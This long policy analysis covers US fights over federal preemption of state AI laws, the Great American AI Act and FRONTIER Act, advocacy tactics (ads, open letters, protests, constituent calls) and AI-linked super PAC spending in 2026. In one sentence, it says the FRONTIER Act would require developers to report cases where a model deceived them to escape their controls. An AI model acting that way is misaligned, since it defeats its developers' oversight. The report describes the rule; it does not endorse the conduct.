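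In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement under which federal rules would implicitly override conflicting state laws, such as Colorado's AI Act. According to Broadband Breakfast, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) replied that the commission has no such power. By then Colorado had already rewritten its law under threat from a lawsuit that the Justice Department had joined, so the order can put pressure on states even if its legal theory is wrong.

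On March 20, 2026 the White House asked Congress to enact a framework under which states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development" or penalise developers when somebody else uses their product to break the law (Los Angeles Times, *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation*, 2026). States could still enforce general laws that protect children and consumers, and decide where to allow data centres. Neil Chilson, a former Federal Trade Commission technologist at the Abundance Institute, saw the framework as "an attempt to build a larger tent" (Associated Press, *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations*, 2026).

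The framework would have removed the laws that safety-aligned groups cared about most but kept many of the child-safety groups' laws. Republicans also considered adding preemption to a package of children's online safety bills, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*. Either approach could have split the coalition by giving some of its members what they wanted.

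### The Great American AI Act

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the first serious offer to safety-aligned groups, a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and hire licensed auditors every six months. In return, it would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models.

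Many members of the 2025 coalition rejected the trade. The AFL-CIO, the main US union federation, opposed any preemption of state authority over AI development. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called tying states' hands "a generational mistake", according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. On June 16, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Utah's Doug Fiefia, warned in a letter that the industry would "weaponize" the clause in court. The next day, groups in Trahan's own state, including Common Cause Massachusetts and the Disability Law Center, pushed back, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026).

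The lawmakers' warning was reasonable. Bullock (2026), a lawyer who works on AI safety, pointed out in *Congress Should Do Something* that no existing preemption law contains the phrase "specifically regulating". Courts would probably consider what a state law does in practice as well as how it is worded. When California banned the sale of meat from inhumanely treated pigs, the Supreme Court struck down the ban because it worked as an order to slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could regulate. Similarly, courts might strike down a state rule on chatbots for children if companies could comply only by changing how they train their models.

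Bullock nevertheless considered the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed. Federal agencies can write detailed rules and set minimum standards, which California cannot easily do. Musk's company xAI, for example, complies with California's law by publishing a very general safety framework. But Bullock thought the draft would do more harm than good, mainly because it would block stronger state laws that might pass between 2027 and 2029. If the draft overrode only state laws on catastrophic risk, Bullock expected most of the AI safety community to support it or stay neutral.

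### The FRONTIER Act and Section 9(b)

The sponsors took much of this advice. They split the draft into separate bills and on July 23 introduced its safety provisions as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. The new text borrowed more from state laws. Developers would have 72 hours to report a serious incident, as in New York, instead of the 15 days allowed in the June draft. They would also have to report some cases in which a model deceived them to escape their controls.

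The bill would go well beyond any state law by letting the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, and renewal would require a new finding. A company that disobeyed could owe up to $10 million a day for each violation.

Section 9(b) contains the preemption clause. It would stop states from adopting or enforcing any law that imposes "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas:

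- disclosure of how developers manage catastrophic risks
- outside audits of that work
- reports of safety incidents.

The sponsors aimed the bill at the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The Illinois law, SB 315, passed in 2026 and requires independent audits. States would keep their general laws, rules for companies that use AI, and laws protecting minors. The bill's wording would apparently still let a state make developers liable for harm, as California's SB 1047 would have done. A state probably could not require a licence, because the clause on audits also covers approval as a condition of release.

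The sponsors evidently meant the clause to cover existing state laws, but the word "new" could refer either to laws passed after the federal act or to any duty beyond those in the act. The clause would also take effect immediately, although the Commerce Department would need months to write the federal rules. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute asked the sponsors to keep state laws in force until their replacements are ready.

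Section 9 sets no end date either, according to the text of *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The July bill would therefore override far fewer state laws than the June draft, but for longer. In December, Fiefia was still objecting to a three-year freeze, which the draft included.

The narrower clause won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the draft but endorsed the bill, according to *ICYMI* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Encode's Nathan Calvin called the bill "meaningfully better" but said important issues remained, and Bullock described it as by far the best AI safety bill introduced anywhere. Both comments appear in her office's *What They're Saying*, a press release that collects praise for the bill and quotes no unions.

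### Floor preemption and the position in December 2026

Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that in September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December. The November elections changed the plan by giving Democrats control of both chambers from January. On November 19 Trahan proposed changing Section 9(b) to floor preemption, under which the federal law would override only weaker state laws. The revision would also add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build their successors. According to Lau and colleagues, Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

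The July bill would override California's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents and also any future state deadline of 48 hours. Under a floor, the federal 72-hour deadline would replace California's but not a stricter 48-hour one. A state law that required stricter audits but slower reports would be harder to compare with the federal rules, because someone would have to decide whether to judge it as a whole or clause by clause. Trahan has not yet published the text that might settle this.

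| Proposal | State laws it would override | Duration | Federal safety rules in return | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget bill moratorium, 2025 | Most laws that regulate AI | 10 years, or 5 under the compromise | None | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Laws "specifically regulating" model development | 3 years | Safety frameworks, incident reports, audits | Sponsors split it into separate bills |
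| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Laws on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | No end date in Section 9 | As above, plus emergency orders | Referred to committee |
| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Only laws weaker than the federal one | Text unpublished | As above, plus rules on AI that builds AI | Obernolte has not signed on |

A federal floor would give industry much less than it wants, because companies would still have to follow the strictest state's law. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argues for one consistent standard. His association estimates that preemption would be worth about $600 billion to the federal budget through 2035. Most of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the estimate rests on the association's own assumptions, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI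 Rulebook* (2026) points out.

The obstacles that protected state laws now make a federal safety law harder to pass. Democrats will have 56 Senate seats, so they would need at least four Republicans to reach 60, and Trump could veto a bill that leaves strict state laws standing. On a December 1 panel, Schruers expected some federal movement, but neither Fiefia nor EPIC's director, Alan Butler, expected a comprehensive law within a year (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

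Delay in Congress helps those who want to keep state laws. "The longer you wait, the harder it gets to do preemption," Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom argued in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026). Every new state law gives more legislators, officials and campaigners something to defend. But delay also leaves the country without the audits and emergency powers that many safety-aligned groups want.

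### What a broad coalition costs

The members united against the moratorium but did not agree on what should replace it. Fiefia thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks and leave deepfakes, fraud and children's safety to the states. Butler wants Congress to match the strongest state protections. Bannon and more than 60 other Trump allies asked the president in May 2026 to test and approve the most powerful models before release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Their proposal is closer to federal licensing than to states' rights, and it goes further than anything California or New York enacted.

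Child safety is the issue most likely to crowd out catastrophic risk, because it has more organisations behind it and legislators can point to children who have already been harmed. Blackburn's stated condition for overriding the states was a federal law on children's online safety and privacy, and it did not mention frontier models. If the 2025 compromise had protected Tennessee's laws more convincingly, Blackburn might have kept to it, and California and New York could have found it much harder to enact their frontier laws later that year.

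The alliance has drawbacks for child-safety groups too. Joseph Hoefer, an AI lobbyist, told Axios that Blackburn's break with Cruz had "frozen" the momentum of the Kids Online Safety Act, because Cruz's committee handles such bills. Hoefer may have had an interest in making the victory look damaging to the groups that won it, but other people close to the negotiations also expected the break to hurt the bill's chances.

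Safety-aligned groups could now create a similar problem for their allies. The FRONTIER Act would introduce federal audits but override a few state laws, which some of these groups consider a good trade. A union that opposes all preemption would gain little from the Act and may fear that a narrow override will make a broader one easier to pass. Trahan's floor would remove most of this conflict but lose Republican and industry support.

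### Could nonprofit lobbying make AI more partisan?

Garlick's *Interest Group Lobbying and Partisan Polarization in the United States*, which covers 1999 to 2016, found larger differences between the parties on bills that more nonprofits had lobbied on. This does not prove that the nonprofits drove the parties apart, since they may be drawn to bills that are already divisive. But the finding is a warning for a movement that needs votes from both parties.

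Before the final vote on the moratorium, most Democrats opposed it and most Republicans were prepared to pass it, but in the end the parties voted almost identically. Well over 100 nonprofits lobbied on it. The coalition recruited both conservative and liberal groups, which may have kept the issue from becoming a partisan contest. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors were evenly split between the parties, and in November members of both launched a House caucus on AI safety and innovation.

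Other evidence fits the pattern better. Parinandi and colleagues found that state votes on AI were becoming more partisan even before 2023, and California's SB 53 lost most of its Republican support once it regulated frontier developers. If Trahan proceeds without Obernolte, her bill could become a Democratic one. A recorded vote on it would be a better test than the 2025 vote, because members would have to choose between federal safety rules and a lighter national standard.

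## Public pressure: ads, petitions, protest and calls from constituents

Groups can also influence legislators through the people who elect them. Advertising, open letters and protests can change what voters think about AI or make them care more about it. Polls, emails and phone calls can show legislators what their voters already think. Most Americans want stricter rules on AI, so advocates need to win over the public less than they need to convince legislators that voters will act on their views.

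In field experiments, a few emails or calls from constituents changed how some state legislators voted. The bills in those experiments attracted little attention, while AI now attracts a great deal. There is much less evidence on the effects of advertising, although safety-aligned groups have spent millions of dollars on it.

### Advertising about AI

The Future of Life Institute launched its Protect What's Human campaign on February 9, 2026, starting in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. It planned to spend up to $8 million, according to its announcement, Hardin's *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (2026). Cardinal & Pine (2026) reported that the institute put $1.2 million into television, streaming and online ads in North Carolina to persuade state lawmakers that they were running out of time to regulate AI. That is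 about 11 cents for each of the state's 11 million residents, so many probably saw the ads only a few times, if at all.

Public First Action has aimed its issue ads at particular politicians. Its ad asking New Jersey voters to call Josh Gottheimer was part of a $300,000 ad buy, according to The American Prospect. Gottheimer is one of three co-chairs of the House Democrats' commission on AI, so the ad could affect policy by influencing him alone, even if few voters called.

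The American Prospect objected that two of the three co-chairs, Gottheimer and Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, were benefiting from ads partly funded by a leading AI company. Public First's network supported Foushee for re-election. Under Anthropic's restrictions, its money could have paid for the Gottheimer ad but not for election ads supporting Foushee. The objection still applies to the Gottheimer ad, because a politician who helps write AI policy may be grateful for favourable publicity whether or not it counts as election spending.

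The group's $15 million project to support Republicans began with more than $7 million in advertising. The ads featured Representative Byron Donalds and Senators Josh Hawley, Tom Cotton and Ashley Moody, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans*. Leading the Future, a rival group, also paid for ads supporting Donalds, so an ad thanking a politician for backing AI safeguards is weak evidence that its sponsor has won a reliable ally.

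The Alliance for Secure AI launched a six-figure ad campaign in Washington on June 30, 2025, during the fight over the moratorium on state AI laws. It made separate ads for different political audiences, and one used a clip of Ted Cruz asking Elon Musk about the odds of "killer robots annihilating humanity", according to QOSHE's *New AI safety group launches ad buy to build right-left alliance* (2025). The Senate removed the moratorium early the next morning. The ads might have added to the pressure, but the lobbying and phone calls of the previous weeks are a much more likely cause.

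The AI industry also advertises. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (October 2025) reported that the industry-backed group Build American AI was preparing a multimillion-dollar issue-ad campaign for federal rather than state regulation. When both sides advertise, their messages may partly cancel each other out.

An ad can also persuade people without getting them to act. Magee describes an experiment in which the political scientists Adam Seth Levine and Reuben Kline sent emails about climate change to 101,451 people. Adding a warning about the threat to recipients' health or food supply made them more supportive of environmental policies, but it cut the number who signed a petition by 13 percent for the health warning and 15 percent for the food warning. In a later experiment with 100,708 people, an email about the health benefits of clean energy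 increased signatures, while one about the harms of pollution reduced them.

Levine and Kline suggest that frightening messages make people less willing to give time and money. The effect may be different for AI, since fewer people have heard the warnings before. But an ad about catastrophe could still do well in a poll while making fewer people willing to call their senator, so advocates need to test for both effects.

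### What voters think, and what decides their votes

Polls consistently find majorities worried about AI. Sixty-nine percent of Americans wanted the government to do more to regulate it. Rogelberg reported that 57 percent of voters told NBC News in March 2026 that its risks outweighed its benefits. In November's exit poll, two-thirds expected AI to do more harm than good, but the questions were different, so the results don't necessarily show that opinion worsened during the year.

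Support can look very high when the question is general. The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) includes a poll of 1,004 likely voters from February 19 and 20. More than eight in ten supported human oversight of AI and wanted companies held accountable for harm. But the institute asked people to choose between opposing statements, and few will choose the one against accountability. The same voters might disagree about a licensing law that delayed a useful product.

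These polls measure opinion. Salience, the weight voters give an issue when they decide how to vote, is harder to measure, and the results vary much more:

- Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, surveyed more than 6,000 people and found that AI had gained importance faster than any other issue. It still ranked 29th of 39, Rogelberg reported in June 2026.
- Navigator, a progressive polling project, found that AI's salience had tripled, from 7 percent to 21 percent.
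- In NBC's exit poll in November, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote.

All three can be true. An issue can rise faster than any other and still rank low if it started near the bottom. Even if a fifth of voters care strongly about AI, it can rank below dozens of issues that more people care about. The exit poll let voters call both AI and the cost of living major factors. It also took place months after the Blue Rose survey, when a long campaign had given people more reason to think about AI.

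The exit poll also combined AI with data centres, so a voter angry about an electricity bill could give the same answer as one afraid of losing control of superintelligence. On election day, voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure on the subject, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution.

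Safety campaigns probably did little to make AI a more prominent public issue. The Future of Life Institute's advertising started in only five states, too few to explain a national change. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, found that existential risk ranks lowest among the public's concerns about AI, below job losses and the effect on human relationships, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The foundation wants people to worry more about existential risk, so it had no obvious reason to understate their concern.

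Advocates can still benefit from anger about data centres, because it makes legislators less afraid of offending AI companies. But legislators could respond with a law on electricity prices that doesn't regulate frontier models. To get a safety law, advocates have to persuade legislators that voters who dislike a nearby data centre also want audits and incident reports.

### Open letters

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. According to the institute, the first signatories included the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, five Nobel laureates, Steve Bannon, and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice. The institute released the statement with a poll showing that Americans did not want superintelligence.

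Most voters will never read such a letter, so it is more useful for showing legislators in both parties that they would not be alone in supporting a ban. A Republican who fears looking like an opponent of technology can point to Bannon, and a Democrat to Rice. Hinton and Bengio also make it harder to dismiss the danger as something only outsiders believe in.

The institute's Pro-Human AI Declaration, published in March 2026, drew similarly broad support, including from Bannon, Senator Bernie Sanders and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader. Its demands included mandatory labels on AI-generated content, a ban on legal personhood for AI systems, and criminal liability for executives whose products cause serious harm, according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026). Critics in Silicon Valley and the White House call the institute's work "AI doomerism".

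A senator who already wants to ban superintelligence is more likely to sign such a declaration, so Sanders's bill to ban it does not show that the institute's campaigns persuaded him.

Early signatures can attract later ones. Magee describes an experiment on the petition website Change.org in which researchers randomly gave each of 400 petitions 5, 23, 41 or 59 signatures. Petitions that started with more signatures attracted more afterwards, although the effect was modest. ControlAI similarly found that the first signatures from British parliamentarians were the hardest to get. A long list of names therefore partly reflects how a campaign grew, and a legislator would be wrong to treat each signature as an independent judgement.

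Advocates can also direct public pressure at a company. On November 18, 2026, signatories to a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". They accused the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organisers also criticised Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. They counted more than 1,000 signatures by November 24.

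A company can change its policy much faster than Congress can pass a law, and a company preparing to sell shares to the public has reason to worry about its reputation. But the statement also showed that people who want similar laws disagree about Anthropic. Public First Action has accepted $40 million from the company, while Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, signed the statement against it. Two years earlier, the center's lobbying arm and Anthropic ended up on the same side over California's SB 1047.

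Advocates who work with Anthropic gain money and the support of a company that understands the technology. Advocates who oppose the company fear that its reputation for safety makes a dangerous race look acceptable. Some of the statement's signatories want AI to advance faster, so opposing Anthropic does not always mean supporting regulation.

### Protests and radical groups

PauseAI protested outside Google DeepMind's London office in June 2025, accusing the company of breaking a promise about safety testing. Two months later, 60 British parliamentarians made a similar accusation in an open letter that PauseAI organised. The protest may have helped publicise the complaint, but PauseAI also contacted politicians directly, so it is hard to tell how much the protest contributed.

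Protests have changed legislators' behaviour in other movements. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam et al., 2013) examined the conservative Tea Party rallies held across the United States on April 15, 2009. Conservative areas would have had larger rallies anyway, so the study compared places by whether it rained that day, since rain kept people at home for reasons unrelated to their politics. Where it stayed dry, the movement grew stronger, Republicans won more votes in 2010, and sitting members of Congress voted more conservatively.

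The Tea Party was a national movement that could threaten Republicans in primary elections, and people knew which party it favoured. A small protest about AI outside a London office lacks these advantages. The study suggests that protests matter most when they build local organisations that keep working afterwards.

Violent protest can harm a cause. In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), Wasow examined Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. Nonviolent protests raised the Democratic share of the presidential vote in nearby counties by 1.6 to 2.5 percent. Wasow estimates that violent protests in 1968 moved white voters towards the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9 percent.

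A radical group might still help moderate groups by making them look reasonable in comparison. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg tested this in two online experiments with 2,772 people (*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, 2022). Participants read about a moderate animal rights or climate group alongside a more radical one. The moderate group gained support when the other group used radical tactics, such as destroying property, but not when the other group only had radical aims.

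The experiments cast doubt on a common argument in AI advocacy, that demanding a ban makes transparency rules look moderate. PauseAI and ControlAI have radical aims but use peaceful and fairly conventional tactics, and the experiments give little reason to think that radical aims alone help other groups. The experiments don't justify violence either, because the participants were members of the public reading about invented groups, and a legislator facing real violence might refuse to meet any group associated with the cause.

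Evidence from a real campaign is more tentative. *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (Ostarek et al., 2024) used surveys of British people from before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted a major motorway in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate climate group. The researchers could not randomly assign who heard about the protests, so something else may explain the link. Friends of the Earth was also already well known, while few voters could name a moderate AI safety group that might benefit in the same way.

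### Emails and calls from constituents

Campaigns that rely on pressure from constituents first have to get them to contact their legislators. In 2019 the People's Vote campaign, which wanted a second referendum on Brexit, tested whether emailing supporters would get them to write to their MPs. The test covered 119,362 supporters whose MPs had not backed a second referendum. *Mobilising support when the stakes are high*, by Turnbull-Dugarte, Townsley and colleagues, reports that 3.4 percent of those who were sent an email asking them to write did so, compared with 0.1 percent of those who got no email.

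In one experiment, emails to supporters produced 3,344 extra messages to 346 MPs, about ten each. Stressing the issue's urgency made no difference. Telling supporters that their MP disagreed with them affected only the most engaged, such as past donors. A group with a large mailing list can therefore generate messages for very little money, but the experiment did not measure whether any MP changed position.

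In a 2009 study, the political scientist Daniel Bergan worked with a coalition campaigning for smoke-free workplaces in New Hampshire and randomly assigned 120 state legislators to receive either emails from its supporters or none. Magee reports that the emails significantly increased support in two important votes. *Writing Your Representatives*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the increase at about 20 percentage points, although each legislator received only about three emails on average. A New Hampshire legislator represents only about 3,000 people, so three emails about one bill may be unusual enough to notice.

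In *Call Your Legislator*, Bergan and Cole (2015) used phone calls instead. In 2011 a consulting firm called people in Michigan, read them a short description of an anti-bullying bill and offered to put them through to their state legislator. The researchers randomly assigned the state's 148 legislators to a control group, which received no calls from the campaign, or to one of three groups in which each legislator was meant to receive 22, 33 or 65 calls over two weeks.

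Legislators in the groups receiving calls were about 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill. The study found no sign that 65 calls worked better than 22, but it was too small to rule out a modest difference. Bergan (2015) suggests that state legislators rarely hear from constituents about most bills, so a few calls may be enough to influence a vote.

The calls came from real voters but gave legislators a one-sided picture of their districts. The firm told people about a Michigan student who had killed himself after an assault, presented only the case for the bill, and connected only those who agreed to support it. Any organised group with enough money could do the same, including one that opposes AI regulation.

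Calls from constituents seem to persuade legislators more than calls from a group's own staff. Camp and colleagues report that in Yan's (2020) *Do Interest Groups or Constituents Influence Roll-Call Votes?*, staff calls made state legislators no more likely to support the group's bill, while there was some evidence that constituents' calls increased support. This fits Camp and colleagues' own finding that lobbyists' briefings had no detectable effect. A legislator already knows that a lobbyist wants the bill, but may learn something from a voter who takes the trouble to call.

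In a 2011 Congressional Management Foundation survey, summarised in *Writing Your Representatives*, senior congressional staff rated visits and personal messages from constituents as more influential than lobbyists, and lobbyists as more influential than identical form letters. Staff have an obvious reason to say they listen to voters, so the experiments are better evidence. But the survey does suggest that groups should ask supporters to write in their own words.

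*Writing Your Representatives* uses the two Bergan experiments to estimate how many messages it would take to change the result of a vote, and what they would cost. Its median estimate is 17,000 messages for Michigan's legislature and 2.2 million for Congress. Including the value of volunteers' time, these would cost $440,000 and $58 million. The ranges are very wide, from $4 million to $500 million for Congress.

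These estimates assume that each extra message adds to the chance of success, but Bergan and Cole found no such pattern. If the first few calls have most of the effect, a group would do better to make a few calls to each of many undecided legislators, and the cost in a state could be much lower than the model suggests. In Congress a few calls might have no effect, because each member was already receiving 1,000 to 1,500 messages a week in 2013.

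### Showing legislators what their districts think

Calls from constituents matter more because many legislators misjudge what their voters want. *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (Broockman and Skovron, 2018) surveyed 3,765 state politicians about opinion in their districts on nine issues. Politicians in both parties greatly overestimated support for conservative policies, and Republicans accounted for much of the error. The surveys date from 2012 and 2014 and did not cover AI. If legislators similarly underestimate public support for AI regulation, accurate polling could make them more willing to back it.

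In *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, Butler and Nickerson (2011) tested whether legislators vote differently when they see polling from their districts. They surveyed 10,690 people in New Mexico about the governor's spending proposals for a special session of the legislature in 2008, then gave a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote in line with local opinion.

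A later analysis suggested that the full effect was nearly twice as large, because legislators who saw the results had influenced colleagues with similar views. But Coppock (2016) withdrew this conclusion in *Information Spillovers* after finding a coding error. The corrected analysis does not provide enough evidence to conclude that the information spread, but it does not undermine the effect on legislators who received the results directly. A group using this method should therefore plan to reach every legislator it wants to influence.

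In *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, Kalla and Porter (2020) had much less success when they invited 2,346 legislators to use an online dashboard showing what their constituents thought about various policies. Despite repeated efforts to interest them, only 11 percent opened it in one experiment and 2.3 percent in the other. Those who opened it were no better at judging their constituents' opinions afterwards.

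The two studies do not directly contradict each other, because Kalla and Porter measured what legislators believed and Butler and Nickerson measured how they voted. New Mexico's legislators also received local results about a decision they were about to make, while those in Kalla and Porter's study had to look up opinions on policies that might never come to a vote. Kalla and Porter's later study is much larger, which is a good reason to expect little from a website full of polling data. A one-page summary of local opinion, delivered just before a vote on an AI bill, is more likely to influence legislators.

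### Applying the experiments to AI

Bergan notes that the parties had not taken clear positions on anti-bullying laws, which left Michigan legislators freer to respond to their constituents. The parties still have no clear position on many AI bills, particularly in states that have not passed one. A few dozen calls could plausibly influence a state representative who has never had to vote on a bill about frontier models.

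That opportunity may not last, because Bergan expects smaller effects on issues that are well publicised or divide the parties, and AI is increasingly both. Contacting legislators will probably work best before votes that get little coverage, such as a committee vote on an amendment in a small state. By contrast, when Congress fought over a moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, conservative activists alone counted 9,000 contacts with senators, and another 20 would hardly have stood out.

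The experiments also tested requests to vote for a particular bill. A message that only expresses alarm about AI gives a legislator nothing specific to do. This may be one reason ControlAI's British email tool has produced so few signatures for the number of emails sent, although MPs also face more party pressure than most state legislators do.

Public pressure can help an AI safety bill pass, but it is poorly suited to protecting the technical details that determine how strong the bill is. A caller can credibly tell a legislator that people in the district want AI companies to face independent audits. Few callers could explain why the law should apply above one computing threshold rather than another, or notice when an amendment narrows the definition of an incident.

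Advocates got less than they wanted on those details in California and New York, mainly because each bill needed a governor's signature. None of these experiments tested whether calls or local polls can influence a governor, who represents and hears from far more people than a state legislator does.

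## Election spending: how groups choose races and what 2026 showed

Election money can change AI policy in three ways. It can put different people in office. It can frighten sitting politicians by showing them what happens to those who oppose an industry. And it can reassure politicians who fear a rival's money that someone will defend them.

Success has to be judged differently for each aim. A group that wants better legislators has to win races it would otherwise have lost. A threat can work even if the targeted politician wins, as long as other politicians avoid the same fight. Reassurance works if a legislator who would otherwise have kept quiet sponsors a bill, which won't show up in election results.

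Candidates backed by Leading the Future won much more often in 2026 than those backed by Public First, but Leading the Future had chosen much safer races. Neither record shows that the money changed who won. There is better evidence that donors get meetings with senior people in Congress, though not that the meetings change votes.

### The Fairshake model

Leading the Future took its method from Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC, which used a very large and well-publicised fund to attack a few critics and help friendly candidates in both parties. The blogger danieleth explains in *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape* that the ads are meant to give politicians a reason to side with the industry whatever their voters think, not to win voters over to the industry's view.

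Much of the money spent supporting candidates goes to those who hardly need it. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, describes a strategy of giving fairly small sums to near-certain winners, which earns or rewards loyalty and improves the group's win rate. Stand With Crypto, an advocacy group linked to the crypto exchange Coinbase, also mostly endorsed strong favorites in 2024. Forecasters gave 27 of its 39 candidates at least a 90 percent chance of winning, and 32 were incumbents.

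The method seemed to work. Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat whom the industry opposed, lost his Senate seat in 2024, and Coinbase's chief executive boasted that being against crypto was a good way to end a career. CNBC noted that Congress then passed a major law on stablecoins, digital currencies designed to hold a steady value. But Trump also carried Ohio that year and had promised to help the crypto industry, so Fairshake's money was not the only reason for either result.

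In 2026 Brown ran again and won, despite more than $64 million in crypto spending against him and for his opponent. White argues that lawmakers now have much less reason to fear Fairshake. That may be too optimistic, because Brown won in an exceptionally good year for Democrats, and few politicians would choose to face that much opposing spending just because one colleague won despite it.

AI companies also had a harder product to defend than crypto companies did. Few voters had strong feelings about crypto regulation, so politicians could please that industry with little political risk, but by November 2026 most voters expected AI to do more harm than good. Rick Claypool of the watchdog group Public Citizen told Sledge that AI companies had underestimated how much people disliked data centres and AI systems that "no one asked for".

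### Why so many ads left AI out

An ad from Leading the Future's network praised Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, for having "fought back against MAGA", Trump's political movement. Another called Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, a "MAGA warrior". Neither ad mentioned AI, Koltai found, and many ads from Public First's super PACs didn't either.

A super PAC trying to elect a candidate will use whatever message works best with likely voters. That may be loyalty to Trump in a Republican primary, and health care or opposition to Trump in a Democratic one. The AI industry had another reason to avoid mentioning AI in its ads, since doing so would have reminded people of something they distrusted.

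Most voters agree with Public First on AI, so it is less obvious why the group left AI out of its ads. One reason is that some of its candidates had little to advertise on the issue. Colin Allred and Alexandra Mealer, whom it backed in Texas, had almost no public record on AI regulation, according to Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us*. Public First said both had expressed strong views privately.

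Leaving AI out of campaign ads is a disadvantage for a group that wants new laws, because a candidate who wins on ads about prices or immigration can't claim that voters endorsed AI safeguards. But the winner knows who paid for the ads, so the ads can still work as a reward or a warning.

A few groups did talk about AI. In Kansas, the conservative group Alliance for a Better Future ran an ad for Senator Roger Marshall that promoted AI and warned that left-wing politicians would regulate it for their own benefit. Marshall lost, but the group had spent only $81,000, and Republicans were losing in many places they normally win.

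### Safe seats and close contests

The two networks chose very different races in the first primaries, in March. Leading the Future's Republican super PAC spent $747,550 on Gober and $511,025 on Jessica Steinmann, another Texas Republican. Trump had endorsed both, and both avoided a run-off by winning more than half the vote. The wins made the group look powerful, particularly to people who did not follow Texas politics.

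Public First's three Texas candidates all went to run-offs. In North Carolina, its Democratic super PAC spent $1.62 million on Representative Valerie Foushee, who narrowly beat a progressive challenger, Nida Allam. Transformer concluded that Public First was giving up easy victories to spend where its money might decide the result.

The contrast later became less clear. Leading the Future spent its largest sum opposing Alex Bores in a contested New York primary, and Public First spent $263,000 in the primary on Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, the incumbent. Public First's co-founder, Brad Carson, told CNBC in July that the group would spend in 50 to 60 races, but it ended up backing 17 candidates for Congress.

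Both networks concentrated on primaries. Leading the Future thought that money spent in primaries was more effective at making its candidates known and shaping their approach to AI, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Primaries also suit a group that works with both parties, because it can support a Democrat in one district and a Republican in another without helping either party win a seat.

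HR NEWS (2026), citing Sledge's analysis of federal filings, reported that by October 26 Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on general-election races and Public First had spent $1.1 million. Less than a third of Leading the Future's spending on these races went to competitive ones. Across both networks, 5 percent of direct spending went to contested general elections.

### What the win rates measure

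Leading the Future backed 48 congressional candidates, of whom 41 won, and Public First backed 17, of whom ten won, according to the Bloomberg report in NDTV Profit. Two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided at the time. Senator Cindy Hyde-Smith of Mississippi lost one of them to the Democrat Scott Colom, according to CBS News' *Democrat Scott Colom wins Mississippi 2026 Senate race, flipping seat in upset* (2026). In total, therefore, 41 or 42 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won, or about 86 percent, compared with 59 percent of Public First's.

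Leading the Future could have achieved that record without influencing any voters. If each of its 48 candidates had started with a 90 percent chance of winning, about 43 would have won without its help. Public First's ten wins are about what one would expect if each of its 17 candidates had started with a 60 percent chance.

These records also count elections in which the groups spent little. Most of their money had gone into the primaries. By July, Leading the Future's candidates had won 25 of the 26 primaries decided, and Public First's candidates had won every race the group entered except Bores's.

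Counting races instead of dollars can hide expensive defeats. White's *Election results* covers crypto and AI super PAC spending on the primaries for 88 seats. The super PACs got the result they wanted in 80 of them, or 91 percent, but 28 percent of their money went to the losing side.

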